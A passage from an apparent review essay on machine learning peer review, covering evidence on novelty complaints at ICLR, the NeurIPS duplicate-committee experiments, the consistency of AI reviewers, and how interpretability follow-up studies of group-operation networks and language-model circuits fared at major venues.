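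*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined 200 papers from ICLR 2025 whose reviews used many novelty-related words. Some reviewers focused on whether the method was new, while others judged the whole system and adjusted their expectations to the maturity of the field. Many compared the work with earlier papers themselves instead of trusting the authors' account. They also distinguished better implementations from new concepts. By that distinction, a more reliable way of running a patching experiment might count as mere implementation, however much it improved the evidence. Because the papers were selected for the novelty-related words in their reviews, the sample doesn't show how common these habits are. The reviews of 18 of the 200 papers contained little real assessment of novelty.

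Few studies of novelty comments try to distinguish between different meanings of novelty. *NovBench* (2026), which uses reviews from two natural language processing conferences to test how well language models assess novelty, does not separate them. Most of those reviews are of accepted papers, so *NovBench* is also a poor source on why papers are rejected.

### Novelty and scores at ICLR

The best evidence on how reviewers behave comes from ICLR's public reviews. These reviews cover every topic at the conference, and none of the studies that use them separates out interpretability papers or replications. The evidence can therefore show whether reviewers care about novelty in general, but not how they treat interpretability papers in particular.

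For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues collected more than 74,000 reviews of about 19,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they had GPT-4o label the strengths and weaknesses in each review from a fixed list of topics. They then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each label was associated with the reviewer's rating before the authors replied. They grouped the ratings into four bands: low, just below the acceptance threshold, just above it, and high.

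| Topic | Weight as a weakness | Weight as a strength |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and contribution | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Methodology and soundness | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Complaints about novelty and contribution had the largest weight in the model, meaning the strongest association with the rating, well ahead of complaints about experiments. Praise for novelty had a much weaker association. The most frequent complaints about novelty and contribution were overlap with prior work, lack of originality and lack of a clear contribution. A direct replication is open to the first two however well it is done.

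This gives the critics some support, but the same reviewer wrote the complaint and chose the rating, so "limited novelty" may be an excuse for a low score rather than its cause. The category also mixes novelty with contribution, so it includes papers whose authors failed to explain what they had achieved. The model also does not predict ratings especially well. It scored 0.49 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and 0.43 using only the number of words in different parts of the review, so knowing what the reviewers complained about improved the predictions only modestly.

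The labels can be wrong. Kargaran and colleagues report fairly high agreement between the language model and human annotators, but novelty is hard to label. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, an annotator disputed three of the remarks the software had extracted. Two were not about novelty, and the third was positive but had been classed as negative.

It is harder to find out how often reviewers criticize a lack of novelty. Kargaran and colleagues report that low-rated papers mostly drew criticism for their writing and experiments. This need not conflict with the large weight for novelty. If reviewers ask for more baselines in good and bad papers alike, the request will be very common but a poor predictor of the rating.

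*PRISM* (2026) compares human reviews with reviews by AI systems. When human reviewers made a claim about novelty, they called the contribution novel 62% of the time. The other 38% includes unclear judgments as well as negative ones, and both figures are shares of claims about novelty, not of all reviews. Claims that a paper was not novel had weaker support in the published literature than claims that it was. *PRISM* attributes this to the method of checking, which gives a negative claim full support only when the search finds the specific earlier work. A replication names the earlier work, so a reviewer can always support the complaint that it is not new, even when that complaint is irrelevant to the paper's value.

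There is less evidence about acceptance decisions than about ratings. Kargaran and colleagues did not model acceptance, but they report average marks by outcome. Papers accepted as posters, the lowest tier, averaged 2.67 out of 4 for contribution, and rejected papers averaged 2.27. This gap of 0.40 is only slightly larger than the gaps for soundness (0.36) and presentation (0.32). Because reviewers tend to rate accepted papers higher in every respect, we cannot tell from these averages what would happen to a paper with a high mark for soundness and a low mark for contribution, as a good replication would probably have.

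*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) learns plain-language rules for making predictions from text. One of its rules for ICLR predicts rejection when the reviews are clearly negative overall. Typical signs include several reviewers calling the paper a minor extension or saying it lacks novelty. The rule makes an exception for papers whose main problem is a request for more baselines or tests, as long as nobody questions their central merit. This fits the idea that reviewers treat missing experiments as repairable and missing novelty as a basic fault. But the rule also lists weak experiments and poor justification as signs of rejection, so it does not isolate the effect of novelty.

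Contribution also seems to matter after the authors reply. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers who initially gave a higher mark for contribution were more likely to raise their overall rating later. This association was twice as strong as the one for soundness, with weights of 0.28 and 0.14. One plausible reason is that authors can address a doubt about soundness with another experiment, but cannot make a replicated claim newer during the discussion period.

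In a much larger study, *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, excluding withdrawn papers. They conclude that factors beyond scientific novelty, such as quick and substantial replies to reviewers, significantly shape acceptance. However, they never test whether papers with low marks for novelty are less likely to be accepted. Instead, they look for features of papers that go with higher or lower novelty marks.

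Their data for 2022 and 2023 include separate reviewer marks for technical and empirical novelty, covering 6,473 papers. Papers with more tables tended to get higher marks for empirical novelty and slightly lower ones for technical novelty. Papers with older references tended to get lower marks for empirical novelty, but the age of the references was almost unrelated to marks for technical novelty. This may slightly disadvantage follow-up papers, since they have to cite the older work they test. However, the correlation between the number of tables and marks for empirical novelty was only about 0.10, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation.

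With those two marks, someone could check whether papers with an old method and a new finding were accepted as often as papers with a new method and a less interesting finding. Jung and colleagues did not make that comparison. The 2024 and 2025 review forms have a single mark for contribution, so nobody could make it for papers from those years.

Jung and colleagues also found that ICLR accepted 44% of papers that came with code, data or other supplementary material, compared with 33% of the rest. Reviewers may value material that lets other people repeat a study, or careful teams may be more likely to provide it. The comparison is about whether authors shared material from their own work, so it doesn't measure how reviewers treat papers that reproduce someone else's.

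### Penalties for very new work

In other sciences, many critics complain of almost the opposite, that reviewers mark down work for being too new. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested this with grant proposals in medical research. They assigned evaluators to proposals at random, so that nobody could choose ideas they already liked. Highly novel proposals got lower scores.

Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found a preference for novelty at biology and physics journals, where manuscripts that cited unusual combinations of journals were more likely to be accepted. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) cites their study to support the view that reviewers have always valued innovation. The journal result and the one about proposals may both be right, because a person judging a proposal has to guess whether a strange idea will work, while a journal reviewer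 can see the results. The journal study was also observational, so the more unusual manuscripts may have been better in other ways.

Neither study examined replications. Both measured novelty by how unusual a combination of topics or references was, and even a very conventional proposal is normally a plan to do something nobody has done. Reviewers might well prefer moderately new work and mark down both highly unusual work and replications. So the evidence that reviewers do not favor novelty in general does not rule out that they undervalue replications.

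ICLR reviewers seem to be poor judges of which papers will prove original in the sense of changing the direction of later research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared review scores from 2017 to 2025 with a measure of how far each paper did so, and found almost no relationship. Reviewers particularly underrated 3,386 papers that connected separate topics. The 2,129 papers that started new topics did not differ significantly from ordinary papers in how much reviewers underrated them.

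This complicates the claim that reviewers are biased towards novelty but does not refute it. Reviewers may reward papers that look new, such as those with a named method and a diagram of its parts, and miss the ones that later change the field. That habit would also hurt replications. If reviewers do this, asking them to care less about novelty would be only part of the remedy, because they would also have to recognise when an old method has produced an important result.

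### A trial of a different bias

All the ICLR studies share a weakness: papers with low marks for novelty may also be worse in other ways. A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving different reviewers the same paper with one detail changed. Stelmakh and colleagues ran such a trial in machine learning, but they tested for bias against resubmitted papers.

The researchers recruited master's students, junior doctoral students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, by offering good reviewers a place in the ICML 2020 reviewer pool. Each participant reviewed one of 19 machine learning papers that no conference or journal had yet accepted. About half of them read in a short checklist on the first page that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. The participants did not know that this was part of an experiment.

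The researchers analysed 133 reviews, 65 with the label and 68 without. Reviewers who saw the label gave overall scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.30. On five-point scales, their scores were lower by 0.46 for quality, 0.44 for clarity and 0.36 for significance. Their originality scores were only 0.21 lower, which was not statistically significant. Learning of a rejection lowered reviewers' opinion of the work's quality, but there is no firm evidence that it made the ideas seem less new.

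The trial therefore does not show that reviewers mark down replications. It is indirectly relevant if a follow-up paper has been rejected once and its next reviewers find out. The trial also used only novice reviewers, although about 35% of ICML's reviewers in 2020 were fairly junior and had nominated themselves.

More generally, it shows that a small piece of information can lower marks that should not depend on it, and small changes in marks can affect whether a paper is accepted. Stelmakh and colleagues cite ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 on a four-point scale were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. With three reviews, that is a difference of one point from one reviewer. The higher-scoring papers may have deserved their advantage, but in Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of ICLR 2027, many papers also tied at the cutoff.

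Positive-outcome bias may also hurt refutations. Stelmakh and colleagues describe earlier research in which reviewers rated studies that found an effect more favourably than otherwise equal studies that did not. A failed replication often reports no effect. If reviewers react to it in the same way, they may mistake their disappointment with the result for a weakness in the experiment.

An adapted version of the trial could test for a bias against replication itself. Half the reviewers would get a paper that presents the three heads as a discovery, and the other half would get the same experiments and results presented as an independent confirmation of an earlier paper. Lower marks for originality in the second group would be unsurprising, since the official criteria arguably call for them. Lower marks for quality would be much harder to defend, because both groups would have seen the same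 evidence. Nobody appears to have run this experiment at a machine learning conference.

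## How much of a rejection is chance

NeurIPS has twice checked its own consistency by having two committees independently review the same sample of submissions. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Researchers whose replication is rejected therefore cannot conclude much from the decision alone, because another committee might well have accepted the paper.

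### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the NeurIPS program chairs for 2014, ran the first experiment. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how they picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers at random into two committees. They divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Authors answered two sets of reviews, and NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee accepted it. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

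The program chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, by which time the conference had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. Each paper had two sets of reviewers, two area chairs and two senior area chairs, none of whom knew it was being reviewed twice.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
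|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with a split decision | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |

The two committees in 2021 agreed on 77% of the papers, mainly because both rejected most of them. The last row excludes these shared rejections and shows the arbitrariness of the process, which is the share of accepted papers that a second, independent committee would have rejected. The 2014 figure is rough because the two committees made only 87 acceptances between them. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have kept between 38% and 62% of the accepted papers.

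If two committees each accepted a fraction p of papers at random, they would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of them. In 2021 p was 0.227, which gives 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. Random committees would also have rejected 77.3% of each other's accepted papers. The real committees' rates were about 35% lower on both measures, which is much better than chance but still closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

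A more selective conference would be more arbitrary, partly because a random committee that accepts only 3% of papers will reject 97% of another committee's choices. But the real committees also lost most of their advantage over chance when they picked the very best papers. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for a talk or a spotlight and the other recommended 25, with only three in common, which is just 8% better than chance. Reviewers presumably find it easier to tell a weak paper from a good one than to rank the good ones, and chairs also chose talks partly for their appeal to a broad audience. Accepting more papers would have helped less than one might hope. If NeurIPS had also accepted the papers that area chairs marked as near misses, for a total of about 34% of submissions, arbitrariness would have fallen to 43%, which is again 35% better than chance.

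Afterwards, the organisers showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers with split decisions and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as a faulty proof or closely related earlier work. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

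Reviewers also notice different things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the 2021 reviews into separate claims. Only 34% of a reviewer's claims also came up in the other committee's reviews. Of the criticisms the model could check against the paper, the paper clearly refuted 18%. The 18% may be too high, because the model read the final versions, in which authors may have fixed some of the problems. Every reviewer of a replication, though, will notice that its claim isn't new, while perhaps only one will notice that the new code corrects a mistake in the original.

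The 2021 experiment was also flawed because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have made the two committees disagree more often. In 50 cases, they replied only to the committee that gave higher scores. NeurIPS accepted two of those papers, so the effect on the number of split decisions was probably small.

### Reviewers' opinions and later citations

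Cortes and Lawrence later tried to work out how much of a score reflects the paper and how much reflects the person reading it. They treated each score as a sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

All reviewers of a paper share the first part of its score. The second part, a reviewer's leniency, is the same for every paper they handle, so the chairs could estimate and remove it. The third is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper, which the other reviewers do not share. The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after the correction for leniency, about half the variation in scores came from the third. Cortes and Lawrence do not find this surprising, since reviewers judge subjective qualities such as novelty as well as more objective ones such as rigour.

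The real subjective share may be higher. If half the variation in individual scores were common to all reviewers, averages over three reviewers should correlate at 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75, between the two committees, but the measured correlation was 0.55. A likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and move their scores closer together, which makes some of their personal opinion look like a property of the paper.

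Cortes and Lawrence also compared review scores with citations seven years later. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they traced, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the difference between the correlations may come from selection, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores cannot predict much. Citations are also a doubtful measure for follow-up work, because a careful replication can settle a question and get few citations when people keep citing the original.

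### Estimates since 2021

Huang calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements of how often a new committee would change a decision. Later researchers have had to estimate this from public scores, which takes less work but depends on a statistical model. Huang tested such a model against the 2021 experiment. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, excluding the 118 withdrawn ones, while the model predicted 21.9% with four reviewers per committee. The prediction rose to 25.7% when Huang also let the chairs' decisions vary at random. For ICLR, Huang found no reliable trend in disagreement between 2017 and 2025.

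In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, based on scores from before the authors replied, the share of ICLR's accepted papers that new reviewers would accept again fell from 56% in 2023 to 47% in 2027. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023, but the papers' scores had moved closer together, so ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases. Only 13% of papers averaged 6 or more in 2025, down from 21%. Most of the drop between 2026 and 2027 came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. Restoring the 2026 number of reviews per paper would have taken about 33,000 more reviews and recovered less than half of that year's drop.

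The two results are compatible because Huang used final scores, and discussion brings reviewers closer together. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.33 at the end of the process. But this may not make the decision depend any less on who the reviewers were. In the 2021 experiment, members of each committee may have persuaded one another, but the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

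### AI reviewers

If the luck comes from reviewers, conferences could try to reduce it with software that reads every paper in the same way. In 2026, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave every main-track submission an AI review alongside the human ones. The consistency of AI reviews depends on whether one compares repeated runs, different models or successive versions of one model.

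Repeated AI reviews of the same paper agree fairly well. In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) describes *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, a study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers, though Voss's title makes this sound like the share of scores that drifted. Across the models in the study, scores stayed within one point for at least 91.5% of papers.

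Different models agree much less. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers judged the same 150 papers. The strictest rated 7% of them a weak accept or better, while the most generous rated 99% that high. The correlations between their rankings were between 0.15 and 0.66.

A new version of the same product can differ just as much. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, released seven months apart, on 183 submissions to ICLR 2027. The share of papers the model would accept fell by 52 percentage points, and no paper moved from reject to accept. In a smaller sample, the two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, so they differed mostly in strictness.

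Matching human reviewers is a low standard for machine review, because human reviewers agree only weakly with each other. Across 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. On smaller samples, three AI models predicted that average somewhat better than the remaining reviewer did, but the differences could be due to chance. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rate AI reviews above those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct.

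None of these comparisons covers follow-up papers, which more consistent reviews could hurt as well as help. Another ICML paper titled *Position*, which opposes automated reviewing without rigorous evaluation, found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much. A replication rejected by a reviewer who dislikes replications may do better at the next conference, but if every conference used the same model and it marked replications down, the paper would be marked down everywhere.

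### Noise and a penalty in the same model

A simple model shows how chance and prejudice combine. Suppose each committee gives every paper an overall score, and the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two committees' scores for the same paper have a correlation of 0.5. This is slightly lower than the correlation NeurIPS measured between average scores, because chairs add some inconsistency when they turn scores into decisions. Each committee accepts the top 25% of papers, which are those scoring above 0.674.

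Under these assumptions, both committees accept the same 12% of papers. Since each committee accepts 25% overall, the second accepts 48% of the papers the first accepted, and the two disagree on 26% of all papers. Both figures are very close to the 2014 results.

If every committee takes a quarter of a standard deviation off any follow-up paper's score, the paper has to earn 0.924 standard deviations above the mean before the deduction to be accepted, and only 17.8% of papers do. This cuts acceptances of follow-up papers by more than a quarter. The variances that Arbuzov and colleagues give for ICLR 2025 imply that the average of four first-round scores had a standard deviation of about one point on a scale from 1 to 10. The deduction is therefore about what a paper loses when one of its four reviewers gives it a 5 instead of a 6.

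Out of a hundred follow-up papers, committees would reject 82 with the penalty and 75 without it. Nobody can tell which seven rejections the penalty caused, even from the reviews, which may cite limited novelty for all 82 papers.

| Outcome in the model | No penalty | Penalty of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the first attempt | 25% | 18% |
| Rejected by three committees in a row | 54% | 65% |
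| Two committees disagree about the paper | 26% | 21% |
| An accepted paper that a second committee would reject | 52% | 59% |

The second row is for authors who submit the same paper three times without improving it. Even with no prejudice, more than half of these papers are rejected all three times. That share is higher than three independent draws would give, because a first rejection is some evidence that the paper is weak.

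One rejection is weak evidence of a penalty. If a paper has an 82% chance of rejection with the penalty and a 75% chance without it, one rejection should raise a 50% belief that the penalty exists to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.75), or 52%. Three rejections of the same paper raise it to about 55%. Collecting more stories does not help much either, because researchers tell each other about unfair rejections far more often than about replications that were accepted without trouble.

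The NeurIPS experiments could not have detected such a penalty, for the reason given in the third row. If both committees share a prejudice, they reject more of the same papers and disagree less often. Cortes and Lawrence warn about this when they distinguish consistency from correctness. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence also see some value in inconsistent mistakes, which may keep a particular type of paper from being rejected everywhere.

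It takes a lot of papers to detect the penalty from decisions. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference between 25% and 18%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs this many in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.25 − 0.18)² ≈ 540

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With the unrounded 17.8%, the answer is about 500. A researcher would need only about 280 follow-up papers if comparing them with many thousands of other submissions, or about 250 in each group if comparing scores instead of decisions. Scores contain more information than decisions because they distinguish a paper that narrowly missed acceptance from one that was hopeless.

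Even a sample of this size would only show that follow-up papers do worse, not that reviewers are unfair to them, because the papers might be weaker on average. A randomised trial like the one Stelmakh and colleagues ran on resubmissions, adapted to replications, would avoid that problem. The main venues could organise one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that ICML ran in 2026 on reviewers' use of language models.

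### Whether follow-up papers divide reviewers more

The model so far applies the same penalty in every committee, but some reviewers probably value replications and others don't. If half of all reviewers mark them down and a paper gets three reviewers at random, one paper in eight will get only reviewers who do, and one in eight will get none. Follow-up papers would then do worse on average and also depend more on luck than other papers. But they could also depend less on luck, because reviewers may find a familiar method easier to judge, or may all agree that a replication is sound and unexciting.

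The closest evidence comes from a question on the 2014 review form. Reviewers had to say whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact, or was "incremental and unlikely to have much impact" even if technically correct. Many replications would fall in the second group. The two committees' answers had a correlation of only 0.27, half the correlation between their quality scores. Some of the gap arises because a choice between two options carries less information than a ten-point scale. Still, the gap suggests that committees find it harder to agree on whether work is incremental than on whether it is good.

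Consistency may also vary between research areas. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) simulated repeat decisions for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2020 and estimated that 59% of accepted computer vision papers would get in again, compared with 70% of papers on generalisation (how well models handle new data). Because a follow-up study can be about any topic, these figures don't show how consistent decisions on follow-up studies are.

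If follow-up papers divide reviewers, the disagreement itself probably does little to hurt their chances of acceptance. Sun and Kejriwal, in *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, examined 775 papers with middling scores at ICLR 2019 and found more disagreement among the reviewers of the rejected ones, but they did not hold the average score constant. Huang held it constant and found that an extra point of spread between reviewers hurt a paper about as much as losing 0.04 points from its average.

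None of these studies reports results for follow-up papers separately, and the public reviews from the 2021 experiment probably cover too few of them to fill the gap. If one submission in fifty were a follow-up study, only about 18 of the 882 duplicated papers would qualify. NeurIPS published both sets of reviews for the duplicated papers it accepted, but the reviews of most rejected ones are private.

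## Interpretability follow-up papers and their reviews

The main venues have published a fair number of interpretability papers that re-examine earlier claims. These papers show what accepted follow-up studies contained, but not how often reviewers reject such work. For example, three successive papers on the same kind of small network each passed review at a main venue, and each explained the network differently from the one before.

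### Two explanations of the same network

The networks learn a task from group theory, a branch of mathematics. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, which researchers number from 1 to 120. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Researchers give the network the numbers of two rearrangements, and they train it to answer with the number of that single one. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible pairs. The network receives only the numbers, with no information about the cards.

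In a paper at ICML 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that these networks work with matrices, which are tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to each rearrangement a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns its two inputs a and b into such matrices, multiplies them, and scores every possible answer c:

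score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. For one such set of 4×4 matrices, the score is the number of cards that end up where they started, minus one. The right answer puts all five cards back and scores 4, while wrong answers score at most 2.

At ICML a year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained networks of this kind with cosets. A coset here is a set of rearrangements with something in common, such as the 24 that move the second card to fourth place. Suppose the first input is in that set and the second input moves the fourth card to fifth place. The answer must then move the original second card to fifth place, which rules out 96 of the 120 possibilities. Similar facts about other cards rule out the other wrong answers, so the network doesn't have to multiply matrices.

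The two explanations are hard to tell apart because they predict many of the same measurements. A weighted sum of the entries in a rearrangement's four-by-four matrix, plus a constant, shows whether the second card moves to fourth place. A neuron that detects the coset of rearrangements that do this will therefore look like a neuron that encodes part of the matrix. Researchers who search for the matrices will find traces of them even if the network never multiplies matrices.

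In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) revisited both accounts. They examined networks with a single hidden layer and found structure that neither earlier team had identified. According to Lan and colleagues, the first two papers were each partly correct, but their results could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

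Wu and colleagues also changed how explanations were tested. If an explanation captures how a network works, it should be usable to prove something about the network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 questions. Their explanation gave such a proof, which ran three times faster than trying every question. They could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Using only the earlier explanations, they could not guarantee anything useful. This is a strong argument that the earlier explanations were incomplete, though the new one also fell short of the 95% guarantee for the other 55% of networks.

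ICLR accepted the paper, which first went to reviewers as *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*. The published title refers only to a step "towards" a unified understanding, which fits the 45% figure better. It is unclear who suggested the change.

*How a network learns a finite group*, a later forum post, compared the two accounts in a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, and found clear evidence against any advantage for the coset account. The author had first planned to catalogue how small transformers learn every group with fewer than 20 members. Those models memorised their training examples but never learned the general rule, probably because such small groups provide too few examples; even a group with 19 members has only 361 possible questions.

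Researchers had a similar dispute about how neural networks do addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. One team described the algorithm a network had learned, and another reported that networks with different architectures learned a different one. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, which appears on the NeurIPS website, argues that the networks all arrive at the same solution, whatever their architecture or random starting point. In both disputes, the follow-up work had an advantage over a replication of an undisputed study. Two published claims conflicted and readers wanted to know which was right, so the follow-up work offered something new besides a check.

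### Known circuits in more models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) extends earlier work rather than settling a dispute. It tests whether the published circuits for four tasks hold up in models of other sizes and at other points in training. Most circuit research examines a single model after training, but companies often keep training the models they deploy.

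The circuit analysis used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. It covered models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. One task was indirect object identification, as in the sentence about Anna and Tom. Another was completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other two tasks concerned pronouns and verb endings.

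Patching every connection separately in so many snapshots would have taken too long, so Tigges and colleagues used an existing method that estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each connection would affect the output. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that gave at least 80% of the full model's performance, considering at most 5% of all connections.

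The attention heads that copy the right name appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task or just before. Later in training, some heads stopped performing their function and others began performing it, but the overall procedure for finding the name stayed the same. Larger models used larger circuits. Claims about the procedure may therefore hold for more of training than claims about particular heads.

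One detail of the original GPT-2 small circuit did not carry over to Pythia. Some heads that suppress repeated words hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the right name, but heads of the same type helped in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong one. A researcher who generalized from GPT-2 alone would have been wrong about what these heads contribute in Pythia.

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2024, although its main tools already existed and its main conclusion was that earlier results generalise. It is probably the best single piece of evidence that a follow-up paper doesn't need a new method. However, it asked a new question, about how circuits change during training, and the answer was far from obvious in advance. Its evidence that the procedure is stable comes mostly from the names task, and Tigges and colleagues wanted the result checked on more complex circuits.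 A team that did this now might have trouble persuading reviewers that its question was new.

### Three tests of the same circuits

Researchers have tested the circuit for indirect object identification more often than any other circuit. In 2024, three teams, each publishing at a different kind of venue, tested it along with other circuits.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied how researchers measure faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. Researchers measure it by disabling everything outside the circuit and testing how well the model still does the task. They can disable a component by setting its output to zero, or by replacing that output with the component's output on another sentence or its average output over many sentences. They can also choose whether to disable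 whole components or only the connections between them. In a forum post about the paper, under the same title, Miller et al. count six such choices that vary between studies.

These choices had a large effect on the best-known number in the field. The discoverers of the names circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's performance when they used averages to disable the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues found that the score rose with the number of sentences in the average, and that they got 87% only when they averaged over about four. They suspect that an average over so few sentences is noisy enough to push the model towards particular wrong answers. An average over more sentences only removes information, as the experimenters intended.

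The score also depended on the order of the names. "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" systematically scored lower than the same sentence beginning "Tom and Anna". The original 87% combined both orders, so it didn't reflect the score for either one. The team also re-examined two other published circuits, and in the post it presents all three as evidence that faithfulness scores depend heavily on the details of an experiment.

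Rerunning the original code would have produced 87% again. Miller and colleagues found the dependence on sample size only because they rewrote the experiments and varied one choice at a time. Their own account also contained loose wording. A forum reader pointed out that "average output" means little unless they specified which texts the average covered, and they conceded the point.

The paper appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling, which was new that year and is not one of the three main venues. Miller and colleagues also released a software library for such experiments, so even this critique included a tool that other researchers could use.

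*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., NeurIPS 2024) applies three statistical tests to six published circuits. Each test checks for one property of an ideal circuit: the circuit performs the task as well as the full model, the model cannot do the task without it, and it contains no unnecessary connections.

For the first property, they compared the circuit with the full model on one input at a time and counted how often each did better. If the two are equivalent, each should win about half the time:

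|P(circuit beats model) − ½| < 0.1

A circuit that wins on 700 of 1,000 sentences would fail this test, and so would one that wins on only 300.

For the second property, they removed the circuit and tested whether the remaining model's performance was statistically independent of the full model's. If the rest of the model still does well on the sentences where the full model does well, the circuit cannot contain everything the model uses for the task.

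The third property was harder to test, because removing almost any connection changes the output a little, and the test needs a threshold for what counts as negligible. Shi and colleagues solved this by adding random, presumably useless paths to the circuit and measuring the effect of removing a connection from one of them. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than removing one from a random path.

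Two of the six circuits came from artificial models built to contain known circuits, and these behaved as they should. None of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models fully met the ideal. The best of them, which continues repeated sequences of text, passed two of the three tests. In two circuits, removing a fifth of the connections made little difference. The discovered circuits were still far better than random parts of the same model, so the tests showed that the published boundaries were imprecise, not that the researchers had found nothing.

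The equivalence test records whether the circuit or the full model does better on each sentence, but not by how much. A circuit would therefore pass if it were far too confident on half the sentences and not nearly confident enough on the other half.

de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for exactly such sentences. Instead of averaging, they searched for the inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's. The names circuit and another, which completes the documentation of computer code, failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary sentences from their own tasks. Anyone who wants to use a circuit in a safety check would care more about these worst cases than about an average. The paper appeared at an ICML workshop.

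Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both this paper and Shi's, so the different venues do not reflect separate groups of researchers with different reputations. Shi and colleagues offered a general framework, statistical procedures and a software package along with their verdict on old circuits. The workshop paper tested three circuits more directly. It may never have been submitted to a main conference, so the different venues do not show that the framework made the difference. Many researchers use workshops for short or early work.

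### Scores at ICLR 2025

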